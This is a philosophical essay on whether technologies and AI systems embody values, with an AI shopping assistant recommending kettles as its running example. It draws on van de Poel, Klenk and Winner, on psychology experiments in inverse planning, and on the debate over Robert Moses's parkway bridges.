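# Judging the values built into AI systems, and the limits of outside assessment

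## What it means for a design to embody a value

People often say that technologies serve somebody's interests, for example that a seat belt serves the passenger or that the layout of a casino floor serves the casino. Philosophers of technology have argued for decades about whether such descriptions can be literally true of an object or are a loose way of talking about the people around it. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. An expert group of the European Union and the engineers' association IEEE have both published lists of values that AI systems should respect, including human autonomy and transparency. A user who wants to know whether a system respects these values can usually judge only from its appearance, its behaviour and what other people say about it.

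Suppose a shopper asks a shopping assistant, a chatbot that runs on a language model, for a kettle under £50 that will last. The assistant recommends a £46 kettle and gives its reasons. The kettle's seller pays commission to the company behind the assistant. An equally good £31 kettle, from a seller that pays no commission, is further down the catalogue. The company may or may not have built the assistant to favour sellers that pay. A suspicious shopper could ask what the makers intended the assistant to do. That is different from asking what the assistant, as built, serves in ordinary use, or what actually happens to the people who use it.

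What the makers of a shopping assistant intended, how they designed it, and the advice it gives can all differ. The makers may have wanted it to find the best buy, but designed it to rely on product descriptions, which favours the sellers who pay commission if they also happen to write better descriptions. A sound design may give bad advice because sellers have flooded the catalogue with fake reviews. Or the makers may have meant to favour products that earn them commission, but shoppers get honest advice because the commission figures never reached the ranking software.

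The philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates these questions by distinguishing intended, realized and embodied values. He uses "value" to mean a standard for judging things good or bad, such as safety, fairness or, in the kettle case, the shopper's interest. Something is of value when there are good reasons to favour it, whether or not people do. An *intended value* is one the designers meant the system to serve. A *realized value* is one the system serves in actual use, whether or not anyone intended it. An *embodied value* is one that the designers intended and that the system serves when people use it properly.

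Van de Poel argues that we need the concept of embodied value because judging a design by its designers' intentions or by its results can attribute to the design something that comes from elsewhere. Designers with excellent intentions can still produce a bad design, in which case the designers deserve the praise for those intentions. Similarly, one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe by design, because the conditions may have been highly unusual or the driver may have misused the car. Philosophers call this the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. For example, someone who has promised a vase to a friend has a reason to keep it from breaking, but that reason comes from the promise rather than the vase. The concept is also useful because realized values show up only after release, and a regulator or buyer would like to judge a design sooner.

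### The dyke and the bread knife

Van de Poel first worked out the idea with Peter Kroes, for objects much simpler than AI. Tollon (2021) sets out their account in *Artifacts and affordances* before criticising it. In their account, an object embodies a value V if its designers designed it for V and its use is conducive to V because they designed it for V. Its use is conducive to V if the object tends to achieve V or contribute to it in appropriate circumstances.

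A sea dyke embodies safety because engineers design it to keep people safe from floods, and it does so because of how they designed it. Somebody can use a bread knife to kill, but the knife does not embody killing, because its designers made it to cut bread. Tollon notes that cutting food may also help to keep people healthy, but health is not part of a kitchen knife's function in the way that safety is part of a dyke's. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being either, because it fails to deliver the well-being its designers intended.

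The "because" rules out good results that come about by coincidence. Suppose the makers of the shopping assistant designed it to serve the shopper's interest, but a bug makes it list sellers alphabetically, and this year the cheapest reliable sellers all happen to have names beginning with A or B. The makers had the right intention and the assistant gives good advice, but it would be a mistake to credit the design, since the same alphabetical order may lead shoppers to worse sellers next year.

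An observer who accepts this account therefore needs evidence of what the designers were aiming at, evidence of how the assistant performs under proper use, and some reason to think that the aim explains the performance. She also has to decide what counts as proper use. Van de Poel ties it to the plan of use that goes with a product, and a company could abuse that. If the company tells shoppers in the small print to compare prices elsewhere before they buy, a shopper who trusts the £46 recommendation has technically used the assistant improperly. So the observer has to judge honestly how people can be expected to use the assistant.

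The hardest case for van de Poel is recurring harm that nobody intended. His example is a recommender system that was built to serve customers but steadily shuts them in filter bubbles. Because its designers did not intend this, on his account the system does not embody disrespect or untruth. He says instead that it *fails to embody* the corresponding good values, and that designers who can see a systematic harm acquire a duty to redesign. This sounds lenient when applied to the kettles, since a shopper who overpays by £15 will not much care whether the assistant embodies favouritism or merely fails to embody her interest. But without intention in the definition, the bread knife would embody killing, along with everything else anybody could do with it. The lenient wording is probably worth accepting, as long as readers understand that a system can favour some products without embodying favouritism.

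### Whether the object is the right place to look

Some philosophers think it is confused to look for values in objects. According to the neutrality thesis, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, technology is a neutral instrument that its users can put to good or bad use. The same entry says the opposing view, that technology is value-laden, "seems the majority position" among philosophers. Outside philosophy, the neutral view is fairly common. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes Noam Chomsky, who says a hammer can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who says engineers invented GPS for launching nuclear missiles and it now helps deliver pizzas.

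The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the most explicit defence of the thesis that artifacts do not embody moral values. Heyndels reduces his argument to two premises: an artifact can embody a moral value only if somebody can identify that value empirically from the artifact, and nobody can. The argument relies on Pitt's definition of a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. Endorsing is something people do, so on this view a line-by-line inspection of the assistant's software would find no endorsements.

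Heyndels objects that this definition confuses a value, such as fairness, with the act of endorsing it. He also thinks the second premise seems convincing only if one describes artifacts in purely physical terms, for example as a piece of steel with a certain shape. That description leaves out that the object is a knife. Calling it a knife already implies that it has a function and that its makers gave it one. Researchers in biology and the social sciences identify functions empirically, and Heyndels argues that values can be identified in the same way, including the values at stake in harmful functions that no designer intended.

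This seems right, but it proves less than one might hope. Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample would refute the claim, and a critic who produces one can still grant that plenty of artifacts are neutral. Refuting the neutrality thesis would therefore not settle whether the shopping assistant embodies a value.

A milder version of this view is respectable and harder to refute. Tollon takes it from Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, who imagine a terrorist pressing a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase holds a small atomic bomb, ten million people die; if it is empty, nobody does. A defender of this weak neutrality can accept that the bomb's presence changes how we judge the act, while still holding that the values belong to people. To assess the shopping assistant, such a defender would mostly ask who chose the ranking rule, what they wanted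 from it, and what shoppers did with the advice. The software would matter as a tool whose effects bear on how we judge the company.

Michael Klenk, by contrast, keeps the value in the object but removes the designers from the account. His central notion is the psychologist James Gibson's *affordance*, an action that an object makes more likely for a given user in given circumstances. A heavy chair affords sitting to most adults but lifting only to strong ones. On Klenk's account, an object embodies a positive value when there is reason to welcome what it affords, and a negative value when there is reason to oppose it. An assault rifle makes killing easy, which there is reason to oppose, so it embodies a negative value even if nobody ever uses it.

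Part of the appeal is that values can then change as users and circumstances do. Klenk objects that on van de Poel and Kroes's account, an object's history fixes its value when it is made. Van de Poel can reply that people redesign things after release, and that finding a new use for an old object and teaching it to others counts as redesign. The other attraction is that the observer needs to know what the assistant leads people to do, rather than what its designers intended, which Klenk thinks outsiders mostly cannot know. Without seeing the company's internal memos, she could compare what shoppers buy with and without the assistant, and check whether the difference grows when they are in a hurry or know nothing about kettles.

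The drawback of appealing to affordances is that objects afford too many actions. A bread knife affords stabbing, and so, with more effort, does a spoon. Tollon proposes grading affordances by their force, since some only invite an action and others nearly demand it. Thoughtful design can increase that force without forbidding anything. He cites the British switch to pension schemes that enrol workers unless they opt out, which by his figure raised participation among eligible private-sector workers by 37%. By that measure, an assistant that names one kettle beside a "buy" button pushes the user towards a purchase more strongly than one that lists ten in a table.

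Klenk's definition ties an affordance to what the user is trying to bring about. Shoppers in the kettle case are trying to get a good kettle, not to send the company a commission, so the steering that a suspicious shopper worries about would have to count as something the assistant affords *to the company*. The definition allows this because it leaves open whose abilities are in question, but an observer who studies only the shoppers' abilities could miss this affordance.

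Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* that it is a mistake to think of putting values into a thing at all. They use "values" to mean what people regard as important. The meaning of values shifts over time and between groups, and strings of zeros and ones cannot contain them. They distinguish AI as a computational artifact (algorithms, programs, robots) from AI as a sociotechnical system, which includes the people who design the software, supply its data, pay for it and use it. People attribute values to the whole system because of how it affects things they care about. This is part of a wider idea called co-production, in which technology and society shape each other and the meaning of a value can change in the process.

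Their best evidence is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of how a social network distributed an advertisement for careers in science and engineering. The wording was deliberately gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw the advertisement. For each page view, the network's algorithm ran an auction that weighed the advertisers' bids and the chance that the user would click. Sellers of consumer products bid more to reach younger women, so showing any advertisement to women cost more. An engineer reading the code would have seen the auction but not the skew, which arose because the auction operated in a market that already put different prices on men's and women's attention.

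The kettle rankings could work the same way. The software may not refer to commission at all, but the sellers who can afford to pay it can also afford the photographs and reviews that push a product up the ranking. To find this out, an observer would have to trace who pays whom and ask people who never use the assistant, such as the seller of the £31 kettle. She should also expect them to disagree. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Israelis may say it embodies the defence of lives, while its opponents may say it embodies hegemony.

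They also use this example against van de Poel, asking whether the system loses its embedded value if attackers find a tactic that gets missiles through, even though nobody has changed the code. On van de Poel's account, embodiment concerns what a system does under proper use in appropriate circumstances, so a value can be embodied but unrealized, as with a dyke when a flood is higher than its engineers planned for. He also doesn't place values in code alone, since his AI systems include people and institutions as well as software. Part of the objection remains, because somebody has to say which circumstances are appropriate, and an adversary, such as a seller who wants their kettles at the top of the list, will change them on purpose.

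### What training adds

The engineers who build a dyke choose the shape that holds back the sea. But the shopping assistant's underlying language model, rather than the assistant's makers, writes the sentences that recommend a kettle and supplies most of the rules that produce them. How developers make such a model affects every view described so far.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. For each passage, the model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, a consumer magazine's test report as easily as a sales brochure.

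Further training narrows this down. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and adjust the weights again to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Many developers publish a *model specification*, which states how they want their AI model to behave and which values it should follow. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers may use the specification to guide the people who rate answers, or turn it into training material directly. The shopping company typically takes a finished model, adds written instructions (such as to recommend whatever best meets the shopper's needs), and connects the model to its catalogue.

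Training gives the model dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of input. These dispositions can embody values, as can the designers' intentions and the outcomes, and they may lack a value that the designers still want. Suppose that raters unknowingly give slightly higher marks to answers that sound enthusiastic, and that the training text tends to describe expensive goods more enthusiastically. The model may then lean towards the £46 kettle even though the specification, the company's instructions and the raters' own wishes all favour the £31 one. A specification is good evidence of the values the designers intended, but somebody has to check whether the model's dispositions match it.

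Van de Poel's account was not made for language models and fits them a little awkwardly. He says that artificial agents which designers build around a chosen set of values typically embody some of them, whereas agents that pick up values from their surroundings embody none to begin with and may pick up bad ones. A language model is a mixture, since it absorbs a great deal from text that nobody selected for its values, and its developer then trains it towards a specification that somebody did select for its values. The shopping assistant also has two sets of designers, at the model's developer and at the shopping company, and they may want different things. Van de Poel's treatment of large systems helps here. Because hardly anybody designs such a system as a whole, he requires only that people designed *some components* for the value and that the system serves the value because of those components.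 The assistant could then embody the shopper's interest because of the company's instructions, even though the model's developer never considered that use.

Van de Poel points out that an adaptive system may also change itself until it no longer serves a value that its designers successfully embedded. He calls this disembodying the value. A notorious example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it. Trolls coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio insist that the racism was never in Tay's code and came from the people Tay learned from. Van de Poel could agree and add that Tay had stopped serving whatever civility its makers had designed it for. On both accounts, the change happened after release, so even a careful inspection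 of the original design would not have found it.

Most chatbots now in use do not routinely adjust their own weights during a conversation, so they are less likely to change in the way Tay did. But developers retrain and replace their models, and companies rewrite their chatbots' instructions. If the shopping company retrained its assistant every month on the conversations that ended in a sale, the assistant could slide from advising people to selling to them without anyone deciding that it should. Van de Poel recommends limiting how far such systems can adapt, monitoring the values they realize, and redesigning them when those values drift. In practice, then, a verdict about the values a system embodies applies to one version of it at one time.

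What an outsider can check depends on their access to the system. With *black-box access*, they can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, they can examine the system's internal workings, such as a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The shopper with the kettle has black-box access. The company that sells her the assistant may have little more access to the underlying model if it rents the model from a developer over the internet. But the company can read its own instructions to the model and its commission contracts, which the shopper can't.

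## Inferring a designer's purposes from a physical object

Physical objects are a fair test of whether an observer can infer a designer's purpose from a design, because they are easier to inspect than AI systems. Anyone can measure a park bench, look underneath it and watch people use it all afternoon, but a shopper cannot see most of what goes on inside an AI shopping assistant. An observer who cannot infer the purpose behind a bench's design is therefore unlikely to manage it with a chatbot. The question matters most for van de Poel and Kroes's account of embodied value, which depends on designers' intentions.

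Klenk doubts that observers can infer a designer's purposes from an object, but psychologists have found that adults and fairly young children infer a good deal about makers from the things they make. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if one asks how much a feature should change an observer's opinion about the designer's intention, rather than whether it reveals that intention outright.

### Klenk's epistemic argument

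The account Klenk is attacking holds that designers' intentions help determine which value an object embodies. He starts from the premise that, if so, nobody can know the value without knowing the intentions. An observer could learn them by perceiving them or inferring them from something else. Klenk rules out perception because nobody perceives another person's intention directly, and because the designers formed theirs long before the observer examined the object.

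So she has to infer the designer's purposes, and the obvious evidence is the object itself. Klenk's example is a designer who makes a component out of wood. The designer may have wanted to save on materials, buy from local suppliers, make the object smooth to the touch, avoid a health risk from other materials, or suit people's taste. Any of these aims would have produced the same wooden part, so the part doesn't show which one the designer had. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The designer could also have held several or all of these aims at once, which gives the observer even more explanations to choose between.

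Design documents are better evidence than the object itself. Klenk grants that design briefs and lists of requirements support fairly reliable inferences, because designers usually write them to make their intentions clear. Outsiders often can't get these documents, and sometimes nobody has kept them, but Klenk argues that there is a deeper problem than these practical ones. Suppose a designer documents her intentions for a prototype, and another manufacturer copies it exactly for quite different reasons, which he also documents. The two objects are physically indistinguishable but have different histories, so on van de Poel and Kroes's account they may embody different values. An observer couldn't tell which is which by examining them, and even with both sets of documents, she would have to decide whose intentions count.

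The replica case seems less damaging than Klenk suggests. Someone who has read both sets of papers knows what both people intended. She still can't tell whether copying a design counts as designing, because the definition of embodiment doesn't settle that, and more evidence wouldn't help. But the case does show that an object alone isn't always enough to reveal the purposes behind it. The same problem arises with ordinary objects. Two councils may order the same bench from the same catalogue, one to give older residents somewhere to rest and the other to drive away people who sleep outdoors.

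Klenk does not claim to have proved his case. His argument concerns only design intentions, and he leaves open that other kinds of intention may be easier to uncover. He also concedes that a combination of design choices might narrow down the possible intentions where a single choice does not, though he adds that defenders of the account have yet to show this. He sketches two replies they could develop. The first is that designers who aim at a value reliably achieve it, so the values a design serves are good evidence of what its designers intended. The second is that very few designs could serve a given value, so choosing one of them reveals the aim. He expects the first reply to fail because some designs miss their aims and others serve a value by luck, and the second because many different designs can serve the same value.

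As he states them, both replies are meant to provide a near guarantee. An observer who only wants to know which purpose is more likely needs much less.

### Working backwards from a design

Psychologists call the reasoning behind such bets *inverse planning*. According to *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning* (Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner, 2019), people know from planning their own actions what a sensible person would do with a given goal in given circumstances. To understand someone else's action, they reason backwards, asking which goals would have made the observed choices sensible, given the effort they required. The paper extends this idea to objects: an observer imagines how she would have built the object under the same constraints, and asks what she would have had to want to arrive at this design.

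Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the idea exactly:

P(value | design) ∝ P(design | value) × P(value)

P(value) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave a purpose before looking at the object. P(design | value) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a designer with that purpose would have produced this design. Multiplying them gives a score for each purpose. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the scores to add up to 100%. The scaled scores are her new probabilities, called the *posterior*.

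A feature helps an observer infer a designer's purpose only if it is more likely under some purposes than others, however striking it looks. Klenk's replicas are an extreme example of features that don't help, because the two objects are identical and only background knowledge about their makers can distinguish them. Wood is usually a milder example. A designer trying to save money would choose it less often where it is expensive, so the observer can already learn something from the local price of timber.

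Suppose an observer comes across a bench with one armrest, in the middle. She considers two possible purposes for it, helping people stand up and stopping them lying down. She has no reason to favour either, so she gives each a prior of 50%. She estimates that a designer would include a middle armrest with probability 0.3 if the aim was to help people stand, and 0.6 if the aim was to stop them lying down. Multiplying each prior by the matching estimate gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The probability that the armrest is there to stop people lying down therefore rises to 0.30 / (0.15 + 0.30), or about 67%.

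Then she notices that the bench has no armrests at its ends. Somebody who wanted to help people stand would seldom leave those out, and she gives that a probability of 0.2. Somebody who wanted to stop people lying down has little use for them, so she puts the probability at 0.8. She multiplies again, starting from 33% and 67%, and the second purpose comes out at 89%. (This treats the two features as independent once the purpose is known. If the manufacturer sells middle armrests only on benches without end ones, the missing ends add nothing.)

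This is a small version of the work that Klenk said nobody had done. Neither feature is conclusive, but each is more probable under the unfriendly purpose, and together they make a fairly strong case for it. The result depends on the estimates used, though. If the council had a long record of buying accessible furniture, the observer might have begun with a prior of 10% for the unfriendly purpose, and the same two features would have raised it only to 47%.

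The result depends just as much on which purposes the observer considers. Perhaps the designer wanted to divide the bench into separate seats so that strangers would be willing to share it. If a designer with this third purpose would include the middle armrest with probability 0.8 and omit the end ones with probability 0.7, and all three purposes have equal priors, then the third purpose has a probability of 51%. The probability that the designer wanted to stop people from lying down falls from 89% to 44%. An observer who had never thought of shared seating could not have discovered from her calculation that a purpose was missing.

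Stopping people from lying down is not in itself a moral value, because a council could want it so that tired passengers find a free seat or so that homeless people go somewhere else. The observer would have to make a second inference, between these two aims, and both would probably have produced the same bench. She would do better to find out whether the bench stands at a busy bus stop or in a quiet corner of a park, and whether the council also locked the public toilets at night.

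### How people actually do it

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) argue that people reason in roughly this way, though few do explicit calculations about benches, and that reading social information from the physical world takes three steps. The observer detects that a person or other agent was involved, reconstructs what the agent did, and explains why. Their opening example is a vulture's wing bone from a German cave, with a notch at one end and a row of evenly rounded holes. A replica produced recognisable notes, which suggests that somebody made a flute 40,000 years ago. Archaeologists train for years to reach such conclusions, but Jara-Ettinger and Schachner think that untrained people do something similar all the time.

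People detect an agent's involvement partly from order, which even infants associate with agents. They drop the inference when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. People also take small mistakes as signs that a person was involved, and in visual searches they find block towers with slight humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones. A picture of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed illustrates the later steps. Children who see it can work out whether somebody was searching for something or just playing, and how well that person knew where to look.

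Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), tested the reconstruction step most directly. They showed 40 adults plans of small rooms, each with up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners, and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped on the way to one of the goals. The participants rated which corner the person was heading for and, where there were several doors, which one the person had used. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a Bayesian model. For every path from a door to a goal, the model multiplies the probability that someone with that goal would walk that way by the probability that the walk would leave crumbs at that spot, then adds up the results for each combination of door and goal. It assumes that people take efficient routes.

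The participants' average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Participants were also unsure in the rooms where the model's predictions were uncertain. An alternative model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, had a correlation of 0.49. In another experiment, 40 more people drew the path they thought the person had taken, and the doors and corners in these drawings closely matched the first group's ratings. A final group of 40 judged whether two piles of crumbs came from one person or two. The model's correlation with their judgments was lower, at 0.76, and the judgments differed most from the model's when people had to compare plausible explanations.

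People make designed objects on purpose, whereas they leave crumbs by accident. In most experiments on designed objects, participants judge whether one maker copied another, which is a convenient question because similarity alone is a tempting but often misleading clue. Schachner, Brady and colleagues, in *Intuitive archeology* (2018), showed 48 undergraduates pairs of toy train tracks, each linking two houses on a grid, and asked whether the builders had copied or worked independently. The students judged identical tracks copied 83.7% of the time when the tracks took the least efficient route, and 32.2% of the time when they took the most efficient one. If they had only compared appearances, they should have given the same answer for every identical pair. Two people who both want a short route will often build the same track, so the shared goal *explains away* the similarity and weakens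 the evidence for copying.

The researchers then changed the circumstances but kept the tracks the same. Participants judged a roundabout track to be copied 83.3% of the time on an open grid, but only 56.3% of the time when a barrier made it the shortest possible route. The builders' goals also affected judgements. When the instructions said the builders were just having fun, 45.8% of participants thought identical short tracks were copies, compared with 8.3% when the builders were trying to connect the houses as quickly as possible. Participants also suspected copying more often when the builders sat next to each other and so had more opportunity to copy. A Bayesian model that included these factors accounted for 93% of the variation in judgements between pairs of tracks, against 69% for a model based on similarity alone.

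Since people may be especially sensitive to efficiency, Hurwitz and colleagues looked for the same effect with other constraints. They showed 108 adults tools that two people had each made by joining a coloured handle to a shaped rod, to press a button inside a box. Some boxes had a round hole that any rod fitted, and others had a star-shaped hole that only the star-shaped rod fitted. When the two tools had identical rods, participants judged that one had been copied 52.8% of the time if every rod worked, but 21.5% of the time if only one did. The shape of the hole made no difference to their judgements about matching handles, as expected, since every handle worked with both boxes.

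The arithmetic is the same as for the bench. In the version of the model that best fitted the answers, the prior probability of copying is 9%, and a copier picks the wrong part 10% of the time. If ten rods would work, two independent builders choose the same one 10% of the time, and a match raises the probability of copying to about 47%. If only one would work, independent builders always match, and a match leaves the probability at about 8%.

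The participants departed from the model by giving too much weight to matching rods and too little to matching handles, even when every rod worked and the rod's shape was as free a choice as the handle's colour. If people do the same with other objects, they will overlook decorative choices, which can be informative because nothing forces a designer to make them.

Children show the basic pattern too. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* (2020), Pesowski, Quy and colleagues gave a version of the track task to 52 children aged seven to nine. The children said a track was copied 67% of the time when it was inefficient and 33% of the time when it was efficient. In another task, 160 children aged four and five built a tool for the box with the button alongside a Cookie Monster puppet. The puppet turned away and always came back with the same tool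 as the child. When any rod would have worked, 68.75% of the children said the puppet had copied them, compared with 40% when only the star-shaped rod would work.

### From goals to values

These experiments show that people can infer where somebody was going, what a person knew, and whether one builder copied another, but none is about moral values. They measure how closely people agree with a model, not how often people are right about real designers. The experimenters also did much of the hardest work for the participants by supplying the possible answers. They drew the three corners that somebody might be walking to, and offered copying and independent work as the only explanations. The observer of the bench had to think of possible explanations herself, and she missed the shared seats.

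*From chopped to cooked* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to judging an ordinary design. It showed people kitchens in the style of the video game *Overcooked* and asked what each kitchen was designed for. People chose the tasks that the layout made easier, as predicted by a model that simulates cooks at work. This result brings Klenk's position closer to his opponents' than he allows. He wants observers to study affordances, such as what a layout makes easier, instead of intentions, but people evidently treat those affordances as evidence of what the designer intended. They are still inferring only a function, though, and a kitchen that speeds up soup-making could serve a charity or a restaurant that underpays its staff.

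In a commentary, *Societal inferences from the physical world*, Tompkins, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2025) argue that people infer a society's values, as well as the identities of individuals, from the inanimate world. The closest experiment tests a narrower claim. In *When Walls Talk* (2025), Nguyễn, Tompkins and Schachner showed 100 American adults two invented towns that were alike except that one had walls, fences and locks. Eighty percent picked the residents of the open town as the ones who felt safe. Even larger majorities thought those residents were happier and nicer, and 90% thought the walled town had more rules.

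Inverse planning could explain this, because building walls takes money and effort, and people who build them probably fear something. But another result fits this explanation badly. The researchers told half the participants that residents had chosen their town, and the other half that a spinning wheel had assigned them to it. A wall shows little about the fears of people who ended up behind it by chance, yet both groups gave nearly the same answers, except that they differed in how many people thought the walled town had more rules. Nguyễn and colleagues conclude that participants were thinking about how places shape the people who live in them, but walls may simply have unpleasant associations. Either way, the researchers asked participants about the residents and not about what the town's planners valued.

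More liberal participants were also more likely to attribute safety, happiness and niceness to the open town. The sample included only 24 conservatives, and the researchers ran the study around the 2024 presidential election, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, we would expect this pattern if people interpret the same wall using different prior beliefs. Similarly, two people looking at a real bench, one who trusts the council and one who doesn't, could both reason without error and reach different conclusions.

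Real designs also tend to have several makers. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests of inverse planning leave out the social setting. It reports that when people act together, a model has to represent their relationship to explain what observers infer about their goals and costs. A bench may combine a manufacturer's standard frame with an armrest that an insurer asked for and a location that a local shopkeeper lobbied for. An observer who looks for the single purpose that best explains the whole bench may infer a purpose that none of these people had.

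### The bridges over the Long Island parkways

The best-known attempt to attribute a moral purpose to a physical structure concerns the bridges that Robert Moses had built over the parkways of Long Island. Moses controlled much of New York's public construction for several decades from the 1920s. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner observed that many of these bridges are too low for a bus, which is about twelve feet tall, with some having only about nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner held that Moses wanted them low so that people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, the large public park he had created, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, could not take a bus along the parkway.

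Winner took this account from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, not from the bridges themselves. The biography draws on interviews with people who had worked for Moses and describes his contempt for the poor and his racial prejudice. Moses also refused to let the railway extend a line to the beach. Readers often remember the story as though the bridges revealed his purpose, but how much could an observer have learned from the bridges alone?

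If the sociologist Bernward Joerges is right, an observer could have learned very little about Robert Moses's purposes from his low parkway bridges. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), Joerges replied that American parkways of the period generally excluded buses and lorries by law. Their planners meant them for pleasant drives through parkland, and low bridges were cheaper and suited the scenery. People without cars also had other ways of reaching the beach. Almost any engineer might build low bridges on a road that buses may not use. Suppose the observer gives low bridges a probability of 0.9 if Moses wanted to exclude bus passengers and 0.7 if he only wanted an economical parkway. If she starts out thinking the two purposes equally likely, seeing the bridges raises her probability that he wanted to exclude bus passengers to only 56%.

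Joerges's point is weaker than it first seems, because somebody also chose the ban. A rule that reserves the best road to a public beach for private cars keeps out people who have none, whether or not the planners considered them. But if planners all over the country adopted the same rule, we can infer little about Moses's own motives from his adopting it too. Moses's aide Sidney Shapiro, one of Caro's main witnesses, suggested that Moses might have wanted low bridges even with the ban in place, because a later government could repeal a law far more easily than it could rebuild the bridges.

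Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper went further in *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?* (1999). They produced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach, and compared Winner's account to an urban legend that scholars keep retelling because it makes its point so well. In their view, no inspection of a bridge could settle its politics, because what a bridge does always depends on somebody's description of it. The timetable is good evidence that the bridges did not cut the beach off, but it isn't evidence of what Moses intended, since he may have wanted to keep bus passengers away and failed. Their more general claim seems too strong, because we can find out whether a twelve-foot bus fits under a nine-foot arch without a theory of interpretation, and further evidence can shift the dispute over Moses's reasons.

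In 2017 the urban historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other New York-area parkways of the period and found that Moses's bridges were noticeably lower. Inverse planning requires this kind of comparison. The bus ban and the taste for parkland scenery applied to the other parkways too, so they can't easily explain why Moses's bridges were lower. A tighter budget or flatter ground might explain it, and an observer would want to rule those out before putting much weight on the difference.

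It is reasonable to think that Moses wanted to keep bus passengers off his parkways. Most of the evidence comes from Caro's witnesses and the blocked railway line, and some also comes from Campanella's comparison. An observer should be only as confident in this conclusion as she is in what an aide remembered decades after the bridges were built.

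## Why software and AI models reveal less about their designers

Campanella could compare Moses's bridges with others because they stood in public, every driver passed under the same arch, and nobody could quickly change an arch's height. Someone comparing two shopping assistants has few of these advantages. People who think digital systems are harder to judge than physical ones can give four reasons. The drawbacks of a software feature are mostly out of sight, and the software may behave differently for different users. Its owner can change it remotely after someone has judged it. And when an AI model has learned from data, nobody wrote the rule that produced a given answer.

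These reasons are not equally strong. The first three depend largely on who is examining the system and how much access the owner allows, while the fourth is a problem even for the people who built the model.

### Costs behind the screen

Inverse planning depends on knowing how much effort, time or money a designer's choices took, and people can infer much of this by looking at a bench. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner argue that people combine an intuitive physics, their everyday sense of how objects and forces behave, with an intuitive psychology of what people want and know. For instance, they can look at two towers of blocks and tell which took more effort and time to build. They can use the same knowledge to see that somebody had to buy a bench's steel armrest and bolt it down, and that it prevents anyone from lying across the bench.

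Suppose the shopping assistant's ranking software includes a line that adds points to a kettle if its seller pays commission. A programmer could type that line, or one that subtracts points, in a minute. Applying either line to a million shoppers takes hardly more work than applying it to one. The shopper sees only a few sentences about a kettle, with nothing in them comparable to the steel and the bolts.

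The inner workings of software reveal less about its designers than most physical objects do, but this isn't true of its interface. If a website lets people subscribe with one click but makes them telephone to cancel, anyone can draw a conclusion about what somebody wanted. Some physical objects are as uninformative as software, such as a white pill, whose purpose nobody can tell by looking at it.

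Software's choices can also cost its owner money, and some of these costs are strong evidence of the owner's aims. Suppose the £46 kettle earns the company £4 in commission and the £31 kettle earns it nothing. If the assistant recommends the £31 kettle, the company gives up £4. An observer might think that an assistant built to serve shoppers would do this with probability 0.8, and one built to earn commission with probability 0.2. If she initially thought the two aims equally likely, she should now be 80% confident that the company built it to serve shoppers. The reasoning is the same as for the bench, but it requires her to know the commission rates, which don't appear in the conversation. Inverse planning therefore still works on software, but an outsider has less information to use.

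### Each user sees a small part

A park bench is the same for everyone who sits on it, but a shopping assistant may give different answers to two people who ask for the same kettle. It can take account of what they bought before or where they live, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kroll (2018) concedes in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that in online advertising it is hard to tell why a system showed a particular advertisement to a particular person at a particular time. The women who didn't see the careers advertisement in Lambrecht and Tucker's study had no way of noticing that they had missed it.

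Users may not know that software is selecting what they see. In a 2015 study that is now mostly of historical interest, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 people about Facebook's News Feed, where an algorithm chose which friends' posts to show them. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that the algorithm existed. Some had noticed that they no longer saw posts from a friend or relative and concluded that this person was avoiding them. The paper takes its title from one of them, who "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]". These users inferred a motive from a pattern, much as the observer of the bench does, but they attributed the pattern to their friends and relatives instead of the algorithm.

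The researchers then showed participants all of their friends' posts next to the ones the algorithm had selected. Many of those who hadn't known about the algorithm were surprised, and some were angry. When the researchers contacted them again some months later, they were about as satisfied with Facebook as before. The sample was small and not random, so it is a poor guide to how many users were unaware of the algorithm, even in 2015. That year, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray surveyed a larger group, most of whom believed the feed left out some of their friends' posts.

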